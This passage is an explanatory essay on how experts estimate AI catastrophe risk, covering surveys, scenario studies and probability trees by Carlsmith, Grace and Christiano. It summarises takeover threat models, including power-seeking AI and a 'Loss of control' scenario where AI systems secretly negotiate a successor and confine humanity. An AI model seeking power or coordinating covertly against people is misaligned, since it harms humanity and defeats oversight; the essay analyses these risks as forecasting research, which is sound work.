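By November, some warnings were about the next few months. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years off. The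 most influential new evidence was a report by METR, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, so outsiders can't tell how much the report should change their estimates.

### Researchers with other worries

Many AI researchers worry more about other problems than about existential risk. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In the AI Impacts round of December 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but under half thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

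Both findings are compatible with a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment. A researcher can assign that probability and still worry more about problems that need attention now. Portfolio makes a similar point. But if researchers believed the 10% figure, it is odd that so few put this risk first, and some may have given a number they had hardly thought about.

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted one commonly discussed extinction scenario, the creation of a deadly virus. He said that making one requires the right parts in the right order at the right temperature, and that a single mistake ruins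 the virus.

Xing's argument should lower any estimate of AI risk that depends on engineered disease. It has less effect on estimates that assume a far more capable system would find some way to cause harm, but Khlaaf thinks nobody can test that assumption. Her objection also applies to confident predictions that all will be well.

### Same question, different wording

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. One asked how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, and the median answer was 5% (mean 16.2%). Another asked only about cases in which humans are unable to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10% (mean 19.4%). Those cases are included in the first question, so they can't be more likely. Perhaps people find a disaster more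 believable when they are told how it could happen.

When the same respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of only 9%, even though extinction was the example given. Some may have thought that people could be permanently disempowered without faring extremely badly, for example under a kind AI that kept them comfortable but gave them no say. Others may have given extinction more weight when they were asked about it alone.

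Questions about dates had similar problems. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events.

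AI Impacts defends its survey results in *FAQ*. Everyone who completed the survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction. The medians for the four wordings used were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. But none of the four questions came with a list of rare events, so the similar medians don't show whether such a list would have changed the answers. Grace and colleagues think expertise may reduce any such effect, and point out that respondents who had thought more about the risk tended to give higher estimates.

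Researchers can also misread their own questions. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on the panel after readers found that it had misinterpreted a question about what the panel would later conclude. Predicting that a quarter of the experts will choose some description of the future is different from giving that description a 25% chance of being true.

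### Who didn't answer

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey round did not respond. If those who did are typical, about 51% of all the researchers contacted would give at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. In principle, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the nonrespondents think.

A more realistic range comes from asking how much more willing the worried researchers might have been to answer. Suppose they were w times as likely to respond as the others, and let s be their true share. The share among respondents is then

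ws / (ws + 1 − s).

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond, the observed 51% would mean that 34% of all researchers were worried. If they were three times as likely to respond, the true share would be 26%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they had no time for surveys, it would be 68%.

Forum readers had the same dispute about the 2023 round, which 15% of those invited answered. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly suspected that unconcerned researchers were less likely to open the survey. Christiano gave an example in which an apparent 40% could really be 20%, which would require worried researchers to be about 2.7 times as likely to respond as the others. That is possible, but one in five researchers would still be worried.

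*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows the effect of a truly self-selected audience. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

### Forecasters overtaken by events

Long-run forecasts can't be scored yet, but some short-run ones can. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's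 Mythos. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that AI had almost reached the forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

Mathematics is another example. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve long-standing problems like those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that AI systems were helping to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, though not all such questions are as hard as the prize problems.

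Forecasters' record is mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters as a group were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. Grace and colleagues think the 2016 survey's predictions of milestones were fairly accurate, but the philosopher Émile Torres says in Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* that many AI experts have a poor record.

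Forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI progress may also underestimate its dangers, and FRI's panel gives some idea of how much to correct for this. When FRI asked members to assume rapid progress, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates of a catastrophe. The median estimate for 2100 would then be about 10% among experts and 5% among superforecasters, still far below Irving's roughly even odds. Most of the panel's disagreement with Irving must therefore be about what very capable AI would do and how well people would respond. A good record at predicting benchmark scores is little evidence that someone can predict either.

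### What "good" left undefined

Surveys also ask whether AI's effects will be good on the whole, with very different results:

| Survey | Question | Share of experts who expect good effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Humanity, long run: good outcomes likelier than bad | 68% |
| FRI panel, 2026 | United States, next 20 years | 57.5% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | United States, next 20 years | 56% |
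| Cybernews, October 2026 | Humanity, long run | 48.5% |

The Cybernews poll described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* had only 103 respondents. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports that 33% of people who work with AI had a favourable view of its long-term impact.

The 68% is a share of people, not a probability. The share of Cybernews respondents who expect an extremely negative effect (9.7%) happens to be close to the average probability that AI Impacts' respondents gave such an outcome (9%), but the two figures measure different things.

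Respondents to the AI Impacts survey decided for themselves what counts as "good". Two researchers could therefore expect the same future, in which people are rich and idle and AI systems make every important decision, yet one could put it in the top row of the survey's five and the other in the fourth.

### Between catastrophe and a humane future

The median expert estimates a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The other 95% includes futures in which few people die but a dictator rules forever, and futures in which free people live off the suffering of digital minds. It also includes disasters that begin after 2100, the gradual loss of control that the Hindustan Times calls "enfeeblement", and futures in which AI systems keep humans as pets.

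The 95% chance of avoiding a catastrophe includes some worlds without highly advanced AI. FRI's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If a catastrophe could happen only in a world with AGI, its probability given AGI would be 5% divided by 0.8, or about 6%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about what futures without a catastrophe would be like.

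FRI has occasionally asked about other bad futures. The same 2026 wave included a question about large economies sliding into authoritarianism. In 2023 FRI brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were worried about it. The bad outcomes considered in its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, included falls in population and very low self-reported wellbeing as well as extinction. Including wellbeing comes closer to testing whether people live well, but a future could avoid very low wellbeing and still not be humane.

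The five outcomes in the AI Impacts survey are the nearest thing to a forecast of a humane future, but using them as one requires guessing what share of the futures in each category would be humane. The survey question concerns the impact on humanity, so a respondent could call a future extremely good even if animals and digital minds fared terribly in it. Suppose one reader guesses that 90% of the "extremely good" futures would be humane, along with half of the "on balance good" ones and a fifth of the neutral ones. Combined with the mean answers from 2023, these guesses imply a 39% chance of a humane future. A more generous reader, who counts all of the first group, 80% of the second and 40% of the third, gets 55%. If both readers think such a future has a 70% chance of lasting, their estimates for a lasting humane future are 28% and 38%.

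On average, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 91% chance to outcomes that weren't extremely bad. To narrow the gap between that figure and 28%, AI Impacts would have to tell respondents who must live well, who must be free to decide, and for how long.

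## Scenarios and probability trees

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way events could unfold, such as a story in which AI progress stalls in 2027 and people get used to the tools they already have. It is more specific than a survey category such as "on balance good", which a researcher can give a 25% chance without having any particular future in mind. Planners use scenarios to test decisions against several possible futures, but scenarios have no probabilities of their own. Forecasters who want a number often draw a probability tree. They divide an outcome into successive steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates.

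### From 512 combinations to ten endings

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five scenarios for how AI might develop, each with two endings. They built the scenarios by morphological analysis, which means choosing the most important variables, listing every combination of their possible values, and discarding those that don't make sense.

The team at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It narrowed them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research as a whole at least three times faster. Another is whether anyone knows how to keep an AI system aligned when people can no longer check its work. A third is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China,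 have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team looked for pairs and triples of answers that were incompatible. For example, it ruled out an all-out AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't give AI that much priority unless progress was very fast. That rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations.

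Another rule excludes any combination with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The two rules leave 336 combinations. The team discarded more as implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups by similarity.

The second rule is partly a forecast that no Chinese company will get two years ahead of everyone else. If one did, both conditions would literally be true, because the leading American developer would be behind. The forecast may be reasonable, but it isn't logically necessary.

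Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but some of the experts thought a long stand-off was also possible, so the scenario now includes both endings. Özcan and colleagues place the scenarios on two axes: how fast AI progresses, and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. They admit that neither axis has a precise definition.

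| Scenario | What happens | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and remains useful mainly for narrow tasks | A bright winter | Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and dominate the market | The agent economy | Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed utopia | Unstable pause |
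| Arms race | The United States and China back rival projects | Hot war | Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and overtakes people | The cognitive revolution | Loss of control |

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes its scenarios year by year. In "The cognitive revolution", AI makes the world healthier, safer and far richer. Most countries pay everyone a basic income, and by 2032 people have agreed to slow down and decide what kind of future they want before making anything permanent. This pause resembles MacAskill's long reflection. But the AI systems no longer act solely in people's interests, and many people have partly withdrawn from public life.

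In "Loss of control", AI systems with conflicting goals secretly negotiate a compromise and build a single successor to pursue it. The successor leaves humans a network of safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. People there are healthy and comfortable and can do as they like as long as they never try to leave, but only 220 million remain by 2196.

The second story resembles the case of a kind AI that gives humans no say, so it is not human-centred, and it is humane only on a very generous view of freedom. The first might be human-centred or humane, but it ends in 2032, too early to show whether its good features last.

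### What a set of scenarios leaves out

The team considered assigning likelihoods to the ten endings and decided not to, so the share that are pleasant should not be read as a probability. It also left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody uses them to do large-scale harm, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers. The share of bad endings therefore partly reflects what governments need to prepare for.

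The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows a similar method. For an earlier set, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways and eliminated all but 13, from which experts chose the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set also has five scenarios, each scored from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, which allows 15,625 combinations. The office added one of the five, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so the set can't show whether the real possibilities are balanced.

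The office treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as outside the scope of its report. The future could combine several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. All five also assume that the UK government does nothing new. This lets officials test policies against them, but makes them a poor forecast of a world in which governments act.

Both groups make some judgements of likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations calls futures without disruption unlikely, and the Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who has compared ways of exploring AI's future, thinks that no method can reliably predict it but that several can reduce surprises. Reducing surprises may be enough for a planner, but it isn't enough for someone asking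 how likely a humane future is.

### Five worlds and one dated story

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak proposed five scenarios that can be assigned probabilities. They first ask whether AI progress will fizzle out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation will continue in a recognisable form, and then whether the result will be good. The recognisable worlds are "Futurama" (good) and "AI-Dystopia" (bad), and the unrecognisable ones are "Singularia" (good) and "Paperclipalypse" (bad). Each question divides the possibilities left by the previous one, so exactly one of the five worlds will come about.

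Suppose, for illustration, that AI progress has a 20% chance of fizzling out. If it doesn't, there is a 60% chance that civilisation stays recognisable. A recognisable world has a 60% chance of being good, and an unrecognisable one has a 50% chance. Futurama, the good recognisable world, then has a probability of about 29%, and Singularia, the good unrecognisable one, has 16%. Together they give a 45% chance of a good world with advanced AI. The fizzle world has the other 20% mentioned above, but Aaronson and Barak don't divide it into good and bad. Readers still have to decide what "good" means, just as survey respondents do. Singularia, in which benevolent superintelligent machines solve humanity's problems, might be humane without being human-centred.

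*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, instead follows a single, detailed, dated storyline in which AI agents take over more and more AI research. In autumn 2027, researchers at the leading company find evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned. In one ending, the company continues at full speed and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that does what a small committee wants, and the world becomes rich. The second ending leaves the committee with enormous power, so whether it is humane depends on how the committee uses that power.

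The dates in AI 2027 make the scenario easier to check. A self-assessment in early 2026 graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the events it places in October 2027 would happen around February 2029. But the grades can't show which of its two endings is more likely, because both follow from the same opening and share the same predictions for 2025.

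### Weak foundations

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the field for RAND, a research organisation. They note that Kokotajlo moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and regard such revisions as healthy. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

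The review's main criticism is that nobody can measure how reliable the forecasts are. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has come true, and forecasters' success with short, well-defined questions may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive. The review cites a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

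Some forecasting models depend on estimates of the human brain's computing power. These estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can move the forecast by decades. A single person or team usually builds each model, and outsiders have made little systematic effort to reproduce the results or check the code for errors.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. The computer chip industry treated Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of chips as a target, and Moore came to think of it as more or less self-fulfilling. A widely read story about an AI race might similarly encourage governments to race, or frighten them into an agreement.

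Most of these criticisms concern forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but they apply even more strongly to forecasts of the following centuries, for which there is less evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and preparing for futures that are plausible and serious, even if nobody agrees on how likely they are. They also want forecasters to estimate how different decisions would change the odds, because a government that knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would help.

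### When detail makes a story more convincing

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, even though it usually makes it feel more believable. If a story makes 20 claims and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 12% chance of being true.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the resulting error the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a thoughtful woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

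Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a break. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen.

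The same error may explain why respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated extinction or disempowerment as more likely when the question specified a loss of control over AI.

A detailed story can still be a good reason to raise an estimate. Someone who hadn't thought of a Polish crisis might learn from the story that relations could break down more easily than she had assumed. She should then raise her estimate of a break, keeping it at least as high as her estimate for the whole story. Similarly, *AI 2027* could reasonably persuade a reader that an AI takeover is more likely than she had thought, even though events have only a tiny chance of following its exact plot.

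### Carlsmith's six steps

Probability trees use the same rule deliberately. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe. The estimate covers systems that are highly capable in important fields, make and follow plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

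| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
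| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore started with a probability of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, or 6 to 12 percentage points, is enough to double the product.

The tree also makes it easy to calculate conditional probabilities. The 5% estimate accounts for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070. If people can build them by then, the probability is 5.1% divided by 0.65, or about 8%.

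Reviewers of the report assigned their own probabilities to the same steps. Thorstad's product was far below 0.001%, while Soares's was above 75%. The tree helped them identify which steps they disagreed about, but it did not make their estimates converge.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only one route to catastrophe and one period, so, as with the surveys, the remaining 90% or so is not the probability of a humane future.

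### How much thinking serves bad ends

In 2023 Grace built a different kind of tree to estimate what share of the world's thinking would serve bad ends. "Thinking" here includes any mental work that helps someone or something reach a goal. AI may eventually do far more of it than people do, so her calculation ignores human thinking and divides up AI thinking.

Grace guessed that agents, meaning systems with goals of their own, would do 28% of AI thinking and use half of it to pursue those goals, which is 14% of the total. She guessed that agents would also gain control of a fifth of the thinking done by other AI systems, which adds another 14%. If half of the agents' goals are bad, about 14% of all AI thinking would serve bad goals.

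But an average share doesn't show how often bad goals would receive more thinking than good ones. Suppose good goals always receive 20% of the thinking. If bad goals receive 14% in every possible world, they never receive more than good goals. If they receive half in 28% of possible worlds and none in the others, their average is still 14%, but they receive more than good goals in 28% of worlds. Grace therefore made a second model with a range of values for each quantity, including the share of thinking that serves good futures. Bad goals received more thinking than good ones in 27% of its worlds.

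She lowered this to about 18% because agents with different bad goals might work against each other, and because thinking isn't the only resource that matters. For example, if the law let only people own property, AI systems might do most of the world's thinking without becoming rich. Her overall estimate of a disaster, including other routes, was 19%, and she warned that it might change the next day.

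Grace's method doesn't depend on a single AI seizing power, so it can include futures in which influence gradually passes to many systems. It also treats good and bad aims alike, by estimating how much effort goes into each. But she made up the inputs, as she acknowledged, and measuring them would be hard. Much human effort goes into winning arguments, selling things or getting through the day, and it isn't obvious how much of that helps or harms the long-run future.

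### Adding up the ways to fail

Christiano's 2023 estimates show another use of trees. When an outcome can happen in several ways that exclude each other, their probabilities add.

| How humanity's future goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but more capable AI that they build does | 7% |
| There is no takeover, but most humans die in some other way, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
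| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The total is his probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The first two rows add up to his 22% probability of an AI takeover. He expected most humans to die in only half of those cases, and thought some takeovers might not be terrible even though people would have given up control of their future. His 9% for further extinction risk covers the deaths of most humans, so some might survive.

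Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He thought only one of them, the 15% for AI systems that humans build, was even related to his day job. He made the estimates before he warned, in late 2026, that a disaster was possible within six months.

They still show how much the answer depends on the question. On the same day, the same person could give a 20% chance that most people would soon die, a 22% chance that AI would take over and a 46% chance that humanity would ruin its future. The remaining 54% includes every world in which humanity has not yet made an irreversible mistake, whether or not its long-run future turns out to be humane.

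Soares and Rob Bensinger graded the outcomes more finely in *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far from Sufficient* (2022). Their grades run from a strong utopia, which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value, through weaker utopias and futures of little value, to dystopias worse than an empty universe. They estimated the probability of each grade under several conditions, such as whether humans build a superintelligence and whether it is aligned. They thought an aligned superintelligence would very probably lead to a strong utopia, and a misaligned one to a future with almost nothing of value.

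Grading outcomes this way is more informative than giving a single probability of doom, because readers can decide which grades count as humane. But the top grades depend on how much of the universe's potential people achieve, so a humane future could get a low grade, as it could on MacAskill's scale.

### A tree for a humane future

A tree for a humane future might, with invented numbers, have three steps:

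1. People avoid extinction and an AI takeover: 80%.
2. Given that, power stays widely spread: 70%.
3. Given both, society protects freedom, treats animals and digital minds decently, and lasts: 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. Raising each by 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, and lowering each by 0.1 gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. Few people could defend an estimate of 70% against someone who preferred 60% or 80%, so a tree like this is too imprecise to distinguish an even chance from one in five.

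The range is that wide only if all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, as they might be for someone who is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. If each is typically wrong by 0.1 but the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the result is typically wrong by about eight or nine percentage points, giving a range from about 25% to 42%.

The 34% also covers only one route to a humane future. Suppose that, if the first step fails, there is still a 10% chance of a humane outcome, through a kind AI or humane successors. That adds 2 points. Suppose also that, if the first step succeeds but power becomes concentrated, there is a 15% chance that the rulers and those who follow them let people live well and freely. That adds another 3.6 points and brings the total to 39%. The probability of a human-centred outcome stays at 34%, because people at large don't decide their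 own future on either of the extra routes.

### Do long chains mislead?

Yudkowsky calls one common misuse of trees the "multiple-stage fallacy". The forecaster Nate Silver gave a famous example in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fifth should be higher.

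The same error could make a humane future look too unlikely. Suppose civilisation is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful civilisation has a 95% chance of passing each of three steps, and a careless one has a 45% chance. Before anything has happened, each step has a 70% chance of success, and multiplying the three together gives 34%. But passing a step is evidence that civilisation is careful, so the chance of success rises from 70% at the first step to 79% at the second and 86% at the third. The correct product is 47%.

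Critics of long chains also say that people rarely feel confident enough to give any step 98%, even when 98% is warranted, so each extra step tends to lower the result. They add that forecasters may describe one route and overlook the others, as in the simple version of the humane tree. Carlsmith's 5% could therefore be too low even if every step in it looks reasonable. Grace suspects that she committed the fallacy in her own estimate too, but guesses that it does little harm.

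However, the direction of the bias depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. Suppose she is reluctant to give any step more than 80%. If she divides an AI catastrophe into six steps and gives each 80%, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 26%. If she instead divides a humane future into six steps, she will put its chance at 26% and the chance of things going wrong at 74%. Soares makes the second kind of argument in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), saying that survival requires many things to go right and that failure at any one of them could be enough for ruin.

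Splitting an outcome into alternatives tends to have the opposite effect. In an experiment that Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in *Support Theory* (1994), people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. When they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%. Listing many ways for AI to cause a disaster, or for humanity to flourish, could inflate the estimated probability of that outcome in the same way.

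A forecaster can check her estimate by building a tree for each outcome. If the cautious forecaster divides both a humane future and its opposite into six steps at 80% each, she gets 26% for each, although the two should add up to 100%. The missing 48 points show that she has overlooked some routes, underrated some steps, or both. Scaling both numbers up to 50% would only hide these errors. She has to reconsider each step by asking what the world would be like if all the earlier ones had already happened.
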